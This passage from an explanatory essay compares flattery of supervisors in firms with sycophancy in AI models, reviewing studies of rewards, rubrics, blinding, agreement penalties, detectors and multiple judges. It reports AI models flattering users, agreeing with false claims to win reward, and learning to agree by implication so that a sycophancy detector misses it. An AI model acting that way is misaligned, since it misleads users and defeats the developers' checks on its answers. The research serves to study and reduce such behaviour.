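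The goodbyes probably explain little of the increase. The model with the highest weight received about 28 more hearts per 100,000 answers and said "bye" in about 2,100 more of those answers. In the original data, a message with "bye" was twice as likely as an average one to get a heart. At that rate, the extra goodbyes would have added only about two of the 28 hearts. The warmer tone more likely explains the rest.

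A heart is an unusual grade because users rarely give one to an answer that is merely correct. The reward model had to treat the 99.9% of messages without a heart as failures, including sound tax advice and justified refusals. It gave some valid refusals low scores, and the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to correct this.

The helpfulness reward came from comparisons by expert annotators, and its score fell as the weight on hearts increased. In this case, feedback on single answers made the model more charming but less helpful as measured by the reward based on comparisons. But the hearts came from users rather than experts, so the experiment can't show that hearts are worse than comparisons by the same users. Han and colleagues also did not measure sycophancy, and a cheerful model does not necessarily agree with false claims.

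### How a rubric turns into a reward

A judge who grades with a thumbs-up or a heart can approve of anything. A rubric limits this freedom because the judge gives points for each criterion and adds them up. A rubric for grading a mathematics tutor might give five points for a correct result, three for a clear derivation and two for avoiding unearned praise. A tutor who compliments a student's wrong attempt loses two points, whether or not the judge enjoyed reading the compliment.

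This resembles Milgrom's remedy for influence activities in firms, which is to limit the decision-maker's discretion. Developers can also see which criteria an answer earned points on, while a recorded preference normally doesn't include reasons.

But judges can still use discretion when they score each criterion. Yang and colleagues, who compared lawyers' rubric scores with their comparisons, list the halo effect as a known weakness of rubrics. A judge who likes an answer overall tends to give it more points on each criterion. If a friendly tone makes a derivation seem clearer, flattery earns points under "clear derivation". Rubrics can also omit qualities that experts recognise but can't easily describe.

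Yang and colleagues cite recent work in which models trained with rubrics followed instructions better than models trained with preference-based reward models. They also cite gains from rubrics in medicine and science, but there the comparison was with a judge who gave each answer one overall rating, so both methods were absolute. These results concern task performance, not sycophancy, and a model can follow instructions better and still praise a bad essay.

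### Rubrics that reward agreement

A rubric can also make a model more sycophantic if its criteria favour agreement. To test this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values from a list of 3,602 that sounded desirable but were likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers. These included supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They then asked a Claude model to write grading criteria for each value, without mentioning sycophancy.

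Some of the criteria explicitly rewarded agreement. The supportiveness rubric favoured answers that validate users' views and penalised those that challenge them. The social harmony rubric instructed the judge to favour answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

Each value had two rubrics, one that emphasised it and one that suppressed it in favour of its opposite. The researchers trained a separate copy of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on each of the 40 rubrics, and another with a neutral judge. After 1,000 training steps, they tested how often each model agreed when it shouldn't have:

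| Rubrics used in training | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Value emphasised (average of 20) | 39.88% |
| Neutral judge | 37.89% |
| Value suppressed (average of 20) | 36.93% |

For all 20 values, the rubric that emphasised the value produced more inappropriate agreement than the one that suppressed it. The gap averaged 2.95 percentage points and was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98. About two-thirds of the average gap came from the emphasised rubrics raising agreement above the neutral level, and the rest came from the suppressed rubrics lowering it.

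The gap was still growing when training stopped, from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.07 after 250 and 1.66 after 500, so a longer run might have widened it further. But the choice of rubric changed the rate of inappropriate agreement, which was nearly 38%, by only a few points, so most of that agreement had some other source.

The researchers had chosen the 20 values for their connection with sycophancy. When they repeated the experiment with 20 values chosen at random, emphasising a value sometimes raised agreement and sometimes lowered it. Rubrics therefore have no general tendency to produce sycophancy. Their effect depends on the criteria, and a developer who wants a kind and supportive model may accidentally write criteria that encourage sycophancy.

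The judge in this experiment gave absolute grades, but the reward was group-relative and was divided by the spread of scores, which can turn a tiny difference into a full-sized reward. The researchers did not repeat the training without the division. They also did not ask a judge with the same values to compare answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether grading with the supportiveness rubric does more or less harm than comparing answers with a preference for supportive ones.

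### What an absolute standard can and cannot catch

An absolute grade can show that every option is bad, which a comparison can't. When OpenAI withdrew HH, it went back to a March version that staff called GG. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, chief executive Sam Altman soon acknowledged that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. GG looked balanced next to HH, but a test that scored each version against a fixed standard for sycophancy could have failed both.

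Grading also removes the reward for harming a rival, unless the graded workers compete for a single promotion, and on a coarse scale a little charm may not change the grade. But a standard reduces flattery more broadly only if it measures something other than the judge's pleasure. "Did you like this answer?" and "Did this answer correct the user's mistake?" are both absolute questions, but the first encourages flattery whether answers are graded or ranked. A developer could also turn the second into a comparison by asking the judge which answer corrects the mistake better.

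Users usually give the thumbs and hearts, while paid labellers usually make the comparisons, so a difference between the resulting models could be due to either the format or the judge. OpenAI collects both thumbs and side-by-side preferences from users in its A/B tests, which may help separate these effects. Researchers with access to that data could check whether the same people favour flattering answers more when they choose between two answers than when they rate one.

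## Changes to the judge and the criterion that reduce pleasing

Firms and developers can make pleasing the judge less rewarding without switching between ranking and grading. They can hide who the judge is, choose a judge whom nobody is trying to please, define more exactly what counts as good, subtract points for agreement, or combine several judgments. Researchers have tested most of these remedies on either workers or AI models, but hardly any on both.

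### Hiding the judge

The best evidence comes from the field experiment with Chinese civil servants. de Janvry and colleagues followed 3,785 recent graduates on two-year contracts in 788 rural townships, and randomly chose which of each graduate's two supervisors would assess her. They told two-thirds of the graduates which supervisor it was at the start of the year, and the rest only at the end.

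The VoxDev summary gives the gap between the two supervisors' scores as 0.22 points with a known assessor and 0.02 with a hidden one. The published article adjusts for county, type of job and year of entry, and its estimates work out at about 0.16 points for known assessors and −0.05 for hidden ones, though the second figure could easily be chance.

Hiding the assessor also improved the work. Colleagues, who answered anonymously and had no say in promotions, rated the graduates 5.34 out of 7 on average when the assessor was hidden and 5.12 when he was known. Monthly pay, which included bonuses for things such as overtime, was about 2% higher when he was hidden. The assessors' own scores did not fall, so the graduates apparently lost nothing by focusing less on the assessor.

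The researchers' model explains why. Suppose an hour spent flattering one supervisor or working on his pet project raises his assessment of a graduate by 1 point, while an hour of work that both supervisors value raises each one's assessment by 0.7 points. If the graduate knows which supervisor will assess her, she gains more by concentrating on him. If each is equally likely to assess her, an hour spent on one of them raises her assessment by only 0.5 points on average, so she gains more from the work both value.

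The evidence on flattery is indirect. About 15% of the graduates said that getting on with their supervisors was the hardest part of the job, and hiding the assessor's identity reduced this share by 3 percentage points. Assessors gave about 0.19 points more to graduates from their own home county, but only when the graduates knew who was assessing them. A supervisor could favour people from his own county whether or not they knew he was the assessor, so the researchers infer that the extra points came mostly from graduates making use of the connection.

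About a quarter of the graduates dropped out of the study, mainly because they or their supervisors changed jobs, but the rate was similar in both groups. All the graduates received grades from 1 to 7, whether or not they knew who the judge was, so a firm can reduce influence activity considerably by hiding the judge while keeping absolute grades. The experiment doesn't show whether hiding the judge would work as well under ranking.

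No training experiment seems to have hidden the judge from an AI model in this way. A model usually has no information about who will judge its answer anyway, but the prompt often reveals what the user would like to hear, and developers can hide that instead. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) tests this with disputes between the user and someone else. Normally the prompt shows which side is the user's, and the model has to answer "You" or "Them". In the blinded version, the prompt presents the same dispute between two people identified only by letters, and this reduces sycophancy.

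Telling a model to be impartial is less reliable than blinding it to information about the user. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026), which covers six models, found that an instruction not to be sycophantic can make a model more sycophantic. But blinding is also limited, because a model often needs information about the user to give good advice.

### Letting someone else judge

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why labellers prefer answers that agree with the user. Labellers may find agreement kinder, even if they don't share the user's belief. Or they may share the belief and pick the answer they think is right. If the second reason matters, labellers who write their own prompts should reward agreement more than those who judge answers to other people's prompts.

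The question of whether muscle turns into fat shows how large the difference could be. Suppose 30% of people believe that it does. Suppose also that they choose an answer agreeing with this belief over a correction 90% of the time, while everyone else chooses it 40% of the time.

| Labeller | Comparisons won by agreement | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| The user who holds the belief | 90% | +2.20 |
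| Someone chosen at random | 55% | +0.20 |

An independent labeller reduces the reward for agreement by about nine-tenths in this example. If everyone held the belief, independent labellers would make no difference.

Shapira and colleagues offer this only as a conjecture, and no published study seems to have tested it by giving the same answers to both kinds of labeller. Existing preference data sets differ in too many other ways to settle the question, but one pattern is consistent with the conjecture. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena's voters, who judge answers to their own questions, favoured agreeable answers more when the stakes were high (a gap of 16.3 points) than when they were low (7.8 points). The crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF, who played the role of a user, favoured agreeable answers less when the stakes were high (2.9 points) than when they were low (12.5 points).

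Users can be poor judges of accuracy. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people did everyday tasks with an AI model that followed one of four sets of instructions. The version that put accuracy before agreement was more accurate when users pushed back, but they rated it less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. There was no detectable difference in the quality of their finished writing. The study had no independent judges, so it doesn't show whether outsiders would have preferred the accurate version.

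There is better evidence that outsiders are harder to flatter at work. *Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) reviews research in which people tend to believe flattery they receive, while onlookers suspect a motive. Similarly, in the interview studies that Peck and Levashina combined, candidates' tactics influenced interviewers more than observers. An interviewer has to ask questions, keep the conversation going and form a judgment at the same time, which leaves less attention for separating charm from substance. Peck and Levashina had thought the opposite result was also possible, because an interviewer who listens actively might see through the tactics.

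But an outsider usually knows less about the work, so a firm could instead leave the rating to the supervisor and let others see it. In studies with 4,612 participants, Rogers and colleagues found that observers often considered leaders naive for granting favours to flatterers. They also thought such leaders less competent and their organisations less fair. This gives a supervisor a reason to resist flattery when others are watching, but the studies did not measure whether leaders became fairer.

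### Defining the criterion

A behaviourally anchored scale describes the behaviour that earns each grade. For handling complaints, a 4 might mean "replies within a day and checks that the problem is solved" instead of just "good". Firms can also train supervisors to a shared standard by having them grade the same sample cases and discuss where their grades differ from an expert's. Both methods make it harder for a supervisor to give a worker a high grade out of general liking.

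Neither the scale nor the training necessarily makes flattery less effective. Supervisors might grade more consistently after training because they all reward the same pleasant manner. A useful test would measure how much flattery raises grades with and without each.

Flattery may work slightly less well in structured job interviews, where all candidates get the same questions and interviewers score the answers by set rules. Peck and Levashina cite an earlier meta-analysis of such interviews, which found that ratings had a correlation of 0.13 with flattery and similar tactics and 0.26 with self-promotion. Their own analysis of interviews in general found correlations of 0.17 and 0.24. These differences are small, and the two analyses used different studies.

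AI judges can use worked examples as anchors. The grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built is given 27 examples from a hand-made collection of 126. It decides whether the user's claim is valid before it grades how far the answer agrees with it. If a message contains several claims, the most serious failure determines the overall label. On the 99 cases held back from the grader, it matched the experts' verdict 92.9% of the time. This figure covers the whole procedure, so it doesn't show how much the initial validity check contributes.

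When there is nothing to look up, such as when a user gives one side of a quarrel, the AI judge in *FIGS* (2026) checks whether the answer goes beyond what the conversation independently supports. It looks for text the user could send or act on, such as a draft email that blames a colleague on the user's word alone. It scores sycophancy separately from empathy, so a model doesn't have to lose points for comforting someone.

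Checking the facts first would also help the boss who pays an employee according to how close his repair estimate is to her own guess. If she got a builder's quote before reading the employee's report, she could compare his estimate with the quote, and he would gain nothing by finding out her guess, but she would have done part of his job. A more exact criterion can also make things worse if it rewards agreement, as with the supportiveness rubric.

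### Subtracting points for agreement

Developers can also correct the reward without changing the judge. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making a model agree with a false claim more often. They subtract this penalty, λ, from the reward of every answer that agrees with the claim.

As before, β is the strength of training. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × reward), then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Let M₁ be the average of e^(β × reward) over the agreeing answers, and M₀ the same average over the corrections. Without a penalty:

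- new odds of agreeing = old odds × M₁ / M₀

Subtracting λ from the reward of every agreeing answer divides M₁ by e^(βλ). The odds stay the same if the result equals M₀, so the penalty has to be:

- λ = ln(M₁ / M₀) / β

If this is negative, training already reduces agreement and no penalty is necessary.

In the muscle example, every agreeing answer earned 0.41 more than every correction. A penalty of 0.41 therefore keeps agreement at 30%, however strong the training is.

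When rewards vary within each group, the penalty depends on the strength of training. In an earlier example, all agreeing answers earned 1, while 95% of corrections earned 0 and the other 5% earned 4:

| Strength of training (β) | Agreement without a penalty | Penalty | Agreement with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35% | 0.45 | 30% |
| 2 | 2% | 0 | 2% |

This penalty produces the model closest to the one ordinary training would have produced, among all models that agree no more often than before. The penalty is the same for all agreeing answers to a prompt, so training can still teach the model which corrections are clearest and most useful. The penalty works the same way whether the rewards come from comparisons or grades.

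However, the penalty only prevents sycophancy from increasing. In small open models, most of the sycophancy was present before preference training, and this penalty would leave it in place. A larger penalty would reduce it. In the muscle example with weak training, adding one more point to the penalty would lower agreement from 30% to 14%.

Calculating a penalty for each prompt would also take too much computing, so Shapira and colleagues propose a single penalty for all false claims, which keeps agreement steady only on average. Suppose agreement starts at 30% everywhere, β is 1, and agreeing answers score one point higher than corrections on half of the prompts and the same on the rest. A penalty of 0.55 keeps the average at 30%, but agreement rises to 40% on the first half and falls to 20% on the second.

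### Tests of penalties and other rewards

Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, but Papadatos and Freedman had already tried a similar one in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024). They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to recognise sycophantic answers from a reward model's internal activity, and subtracted the probe's score from the reward.

Papadatos and Freedman then had a language model comment on 300 poems after the user said he liked the poem, said he disliked it, or gave no opinion. They used the reward to pick the best of up to 32 comments. As the number of comments grew, the chosen one depended more on the user's opinion with the original reward, but less with the penalty added. They left possible losses in performance for later research.

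A newer test had mixed results. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) trained five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on a reward with several parts, one of which targeted pressure from people who claim authority. The models gave in to a user's suggested answer 15 to 17 percentage points less often, but still did so in 53% to 64% of cases. On questions of opinion, the training did not help against emotional pressure, which it had not covered.

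*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) describes a method that uses the Bayesian Truth Serum and needs neither a penalty nor human preferences. The Bayesian Truth Serum is a scoring rule for surveys in which respondents give their own answer and predict what the others will say. An answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted. In the paper, several answers by one model to the same question took the place of the respondents. On one data set, sycophancy fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy when the user had made a claim rose from 80% to 93%.

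This reward is relative because each answer's score depends on the others in its group. Relative scoring can therefore reduce sycophancy if it measures something other than what pleases the user. But if the model's own knowledge supports a wrong answer, the reward will preserve the mistake. Rewarding only the predictions worked almost as well, for unknown reasons, so the method may not work for the reason its designers had in mind.

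No experiment seems to have tested a rule that lowers workers' ratings for agreeing with their supervisor. Workers could respond to such a rule by disagreeing for show, and it would penalize workers whose honest estimates happened to match the supervisor's guess.

### Detecting agreement reliably

An agreement penalty requires a way to detect when an answer supports a false claim. Even people often disagree about this. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), three people judged whether 300 answers endorsed the user's conduct, and pairs of them agreed only 75.2% of the time on average. GPT-4o matched the majority verdict on 81.5% of the answers. In *SyPS* (2026), an AI grader matched 86.4% of 500 human labels.

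Judges still disagree when they follow written rules. Three annotators applied the test from *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* to 48 conversations, and pairs of them reached the same final verdict 86.1% of the time. They disagreed most about whether the user had given the model a cue to follow.

A detector that works well before training can also fail once a model trains against it. Suppose it catches nine in ten agreeing answers and never raises a false alarm, but misses answers that agree only by implication. In the muscle example, strong training with a penalty of one point would have this effect:

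| Type of answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees, and the detector notices | 27% | 1.5% |
| Agrees, but the detector misses it | 3% | 24% |
| Corrects the user | 70% | 74% |

A developer who relied on the detector would think that agreement had almost disappeared, when it had fallen only from 30% to 26%. Shapira and colleagues warn of this problem, because models can agree through hints or selective framing that is hard to tell from neutrality. The developer therefore needs people or a different detector to check the result.

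### Using several judges

In the model de Janvry and colleagues use, averaging two supervisors' assessments gives workers the same incentives as picking one of the two at random to do the assessment. Either way, an hour spent pleasing one supervisor counts half as much as it would if that supervisor alone decided. With five judges it would count a fifth as much, though a manner that pleases all five would still be rewarded in full.

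A newspaper study by Wu (2017), which de Janvry and colleagues cite, gives some support for using more than one judge. Reporters in the study did better work when both mid-level and top editors made editorial decisions. But the Chinese government had chosen to use one assessor partly because two leaders who gave the same person very different ratings might create political or legal problems.

Disagreement between AI judges causes no such trouble, but each additional judge requires more computing. As with averaging reward models, combining judges doesn't remove a bias they share, and a majority vote can strengthen it. If three judges each prefer a flattering answer 60% of the time, and their choices are otherwise independent, the majority will prefer it about 65% of the time.

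### Assessing each answer before comparing

A developer can also combine the two formats. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, had AI judges assess each answer without seeing the other, then compare the two with those assessments in view. They used 319 misleading pairs, in which the worse answer looked good but did not follow the instruction, and 1,131 human verdicts on ordinary pairs from MT-Bench. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the human ones:

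| Judge and type of pair | Scoring separately | Comparing | Assessing, then comparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, misleading | 52.4 | 36.1 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4o mini, misleading | 78.1 | 68.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4, misleading | 82.8 | 77.7 | 80.9 |
| GPT-4o, misleading | 87.8 | 85.9 | 86.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, ordinary | 51.6 | 60.7 | 61.4 |
| GPT-4o mini, ordinary | 61.7 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| GPT-4, ordinary | 54.6 | 67.9 | 65.3 |
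| GPT-4o, ordinary | 52.3 | 69.4 | 69.5 |

On misleading pairs, the combination helped the weaker judges a lot and GPT-4o hardly at all. On ordinary pairs, it kept most of the advantage that comparing has over scoring. GPT-4o was the strongest judge tested and is now an old model, so current judges may gain little.

Jeong and colleagues also read the explanations behind 100 wrong comparisons. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described the worse answer's weaknesses but gave them too little weight and chose that answer anyway. This fits the idea that comparing can increase the influence of distractor features. Writing a separate assessment of each answer helped much less when the judge could see both. GPT-3.5 Turbo then reached only 37.6% on misleading pairs, so the benefit came mainly from hiding the other answer.

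The misleading answers were polished rather than flattering, so the test doesn't show directly that the combination would reduce sycophancy.

The added computation depends on how often a developer can reuse the assessments. For a single pair, assessing both answers before comparing them takes three runs of the model instead of one. Comparing every pair among 16 answers already takes 120 runs, and the assessments add only 16 more.

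A supervisor could similarly write an assessment of each worker before ranking the team. No experiment seems to have tested whether this makes flattery less effective. It might help less than it does with AI judges, because a supervisor can't forget the rest of her team while she assesses one worker.
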